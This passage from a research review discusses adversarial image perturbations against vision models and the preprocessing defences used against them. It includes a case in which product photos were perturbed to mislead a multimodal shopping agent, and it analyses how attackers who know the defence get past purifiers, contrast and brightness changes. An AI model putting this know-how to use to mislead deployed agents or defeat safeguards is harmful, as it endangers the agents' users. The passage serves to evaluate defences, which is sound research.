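Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*. They tested a shopping agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The agent had to find a requested product among five on a web page, and the attacker perturbed the photo of one of the wrong products. The perturbation budget was 64/255, large enough for people to see the changes. The table shows how often the agent still chose correctly on 60 attacked pages.

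| Defence | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 16/255 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier, more noise | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and noise lost most of their benefit once the attacker knew about them. The diffusion purifiers, which work much like DiffPure, kept much more of theirs. Lin and colleagues treat the purifiers' scores against aware attackers as upper bounds, since a better attack might lower them. Lin and colleagues did not test contrast or brightness changes.

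Other purifiers have done much worse. *TARO* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two standard diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.0% under an attack designed to bypass such defences, although a newer purifier did better. An attacker may not need to know which purifier the defender uses. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations made against one purifier also worked against others, all of which had given real protection against an ordinary attack.

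These results range from complete collapse to a loss of about 8 points, so a good score against an unaware attacker is a poor guide to what an aware one could do. *Keep It Real* (2025), a paper on defences that compress images, also warns that researchers often overstate a defence's robustness when they haven't tested it with strong, tailored attacks.

### Contrast and brightness changes hide very little

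A contrast change would hardly obstruct an aware attacker. It scales each small change to the image by *c*, so the gradient with respect to the original image is roughly *c* times the gradient at the faded image. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying the gradient by 0.4 or 0.05 doesn't change the attack.

The brightness corruption is also smooth over most of its range. Where pixels reach the maximum, the attacker can still use colour or concentrate on darker parts of the picture. Neither corruption is random. The only step that blocks gradients is rounding to whole numbers, and Athalye and colleagues got past much coarser rounding.

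Guo and colleagues expected median filtering to be a weak defence because an attacker can calculate gradients through it. The same objection applies more strongly to contrast changes, which have a simpler formula.

Knowing about a contrast change might not help the attacker much. In the linear example, the same perturbation *δ* lowers the score most for every *c*, so an aware and an unaware attacker would both choose it. A test with an unaware attacker would then be as hard as a test with an aware one.

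This probably holds less well for deep networks, which aren't linear. In the bird-species experiment by dlfelps, a brightness change altered the predicted label for most images attacked with projected gradient descent. At least some of those perturbations depended on the original brightness, so an attacker who planned for the change could probably have done better.

### How unaware were the attackers?

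An attacker unaware of a defence may still make a perturbation that survives it. The unaware attackers in the shopping test had already optimised some of their perturbations to survive JPEG compression, resizing, noise and blur, because websites often process images in these ways.

The result can depend heavily on the range of conditions the attacker prepares for. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues asked the model questions about text in photos and attacked the photos with a budget of 8/255. JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% when the attacker had prepared only for qualities of 60 to 95, but accuracy fell to 57.1% when they added a perturbation prepared for qualities of 10 to 95. At quality 50, the extra perturbation made almost no difference.

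Some attacks vary brightness for a different reason: to make perturbations work on other models. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack*, randomly darkened the attacked image during optimisation, multiplying its brightness by a factor between 1/16 and 1. They made perturbations on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255. With the darkening, the average success rate on three networks trained on attacked images rose from 12.2% to 24.6%, while the rate on Inception v3 itself fell slightly, from 99.9% to 96.8%.

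A perturbation made this way probably tolerates darkening well, but the researchers did not measure that separately. Its tolerance of the ImageNet-C brightness corruption, which makes images lighter, is even less certain.

In *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2024) used brightness to improve a universal perturbation called DO-UAP. They slightly brightened the training images before adding the perturbation, which had a budget of 12/255. The next table shows the attack's average success rate against CLIP in image-text retrieval for different ranges of brightening.

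| Range of brightening | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92.78% |
| 0 to 0.05 | 94.36% |
| 0 to 0.10 | 91.58% |
| 0 to 0.15 | 90.77% |
| 0 to 0.20 | 90.96% |

They chose brightening over noise, compression, flips and crops because it was the only change that made CLIP's embeddings of the images and their texts more similar. The small gain came from the narrowest brightness range, which reaches only half of ImageNet-C's level 1 if both use the same scale.

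DO-UAP brightens the picture before adding the perturbation, while a preprocessing defence brightens both together. For a grey pixel that stays below the maximum, the order makes no difference if the change simply adds *c*:

(*x* + *c*) + *δ* = (*x* + *δ*) + *c*.

On such pixels, DO-UAP's training would prepare it for a slight brightness increase. The success rates in the table don't test this, because they come from images that no defence had altered.

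A brightness change that fails against an attack prepared for varied brightness might still work against a less careful attacker. Success against the prepared attack is better evidence for the defence than success against an ordinary one.

### Do universal perturbations tolerate these changes by default?

Because a universal perturbation has to work on many different photos, its training may make it tolerant of contrast and brightness changes, even if the attacker never applies any. This is a hypothesis, but it would help explain why DarkSAM withstood both corruptions.

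The hypothesis is more plausible for brightness than for contrast. Raising the brightness of a grey pixel lightens the picture but leaves the perturbation at full size, much like adding the perturbation to a photo that was already light. Lowering the contrast fades the picture and also shrinks the perturbation. Training on naturally faded photos helps the perturbation work on a faded picture, but doesn't help it work at reduced strength.

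Xu and Singh (2022), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that ordinary universal perturbations can also be quite fragile when they are altered before being added to unaltered photos, as might happen with a sticker on a camera lens. The original perturbation changed the label on 95.5% of ImageNet images. Shifts of up to two pixels reduced that to an average of 52.6%, and rotations of up to 20 degrees reduced it to 16.3%. A mixture of slight rotation, resizing, contrast and brightness changes reduced it to 44.9%.

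A perturbation can therefore work on many images and still fail under some changes. But Xu and Singh did not test contrast or brightness alone on the ordinary perturbations, so rotation and resizing could have caused most of the loss in the mixed test. They also altered only the perturbation, whereas a preprocessing defence alters the image too.

Researchers could test the hypothesis by making several universal perturbations for the same model, some from photos with similar brightness and contrast and others from a varied set. They would match the perturbations for budget and initial success, then apply the corruptions at every severity level to clean and attacked images. If the hypothesis is right, the recovery fraction should be higher for perturbations made from the similar photos. Comparing universal with single-image perturbations would be easier but less conclusive, because the two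 also differ in other ways, such as how much of the pattern is coarse.

### How far a failure extends

The reuse argument holds only if the aware attacker is at least as well equipped as the unaware one. If a perturbation of 10/255 survives a contrast change, an attacker limited to 4/255 can't reuse it. An attacker who has neither the model nor the finished perturbation can't reuse it either. This lack of access matters less for universal perturbations, because one person can make the pattern and give it to many others.

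A failure also applies only to the corruption, severity level and model tested. DarkSAM's survival under contrast and brightness changes is weak evidence about blur, which restored many of CLIP's predictions on attacked images. The same filter can also work much better on one model than on another, as with ResNet50 and EfficientNetB0. Even on a single model, a defence that fails against a universal perturbation may still work against a more fragile one made for a single image.

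Two weak defences can occasionally be useful together. In CIFAR-10 tests by Stalder and colleagues, a bilateral filter that was almost useless alone helped considerably when combined with noise. A contrast change that fails alone could in principle do the same, although it lacks the smoothing that made the filter useful. Athalye and colleagues note that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.
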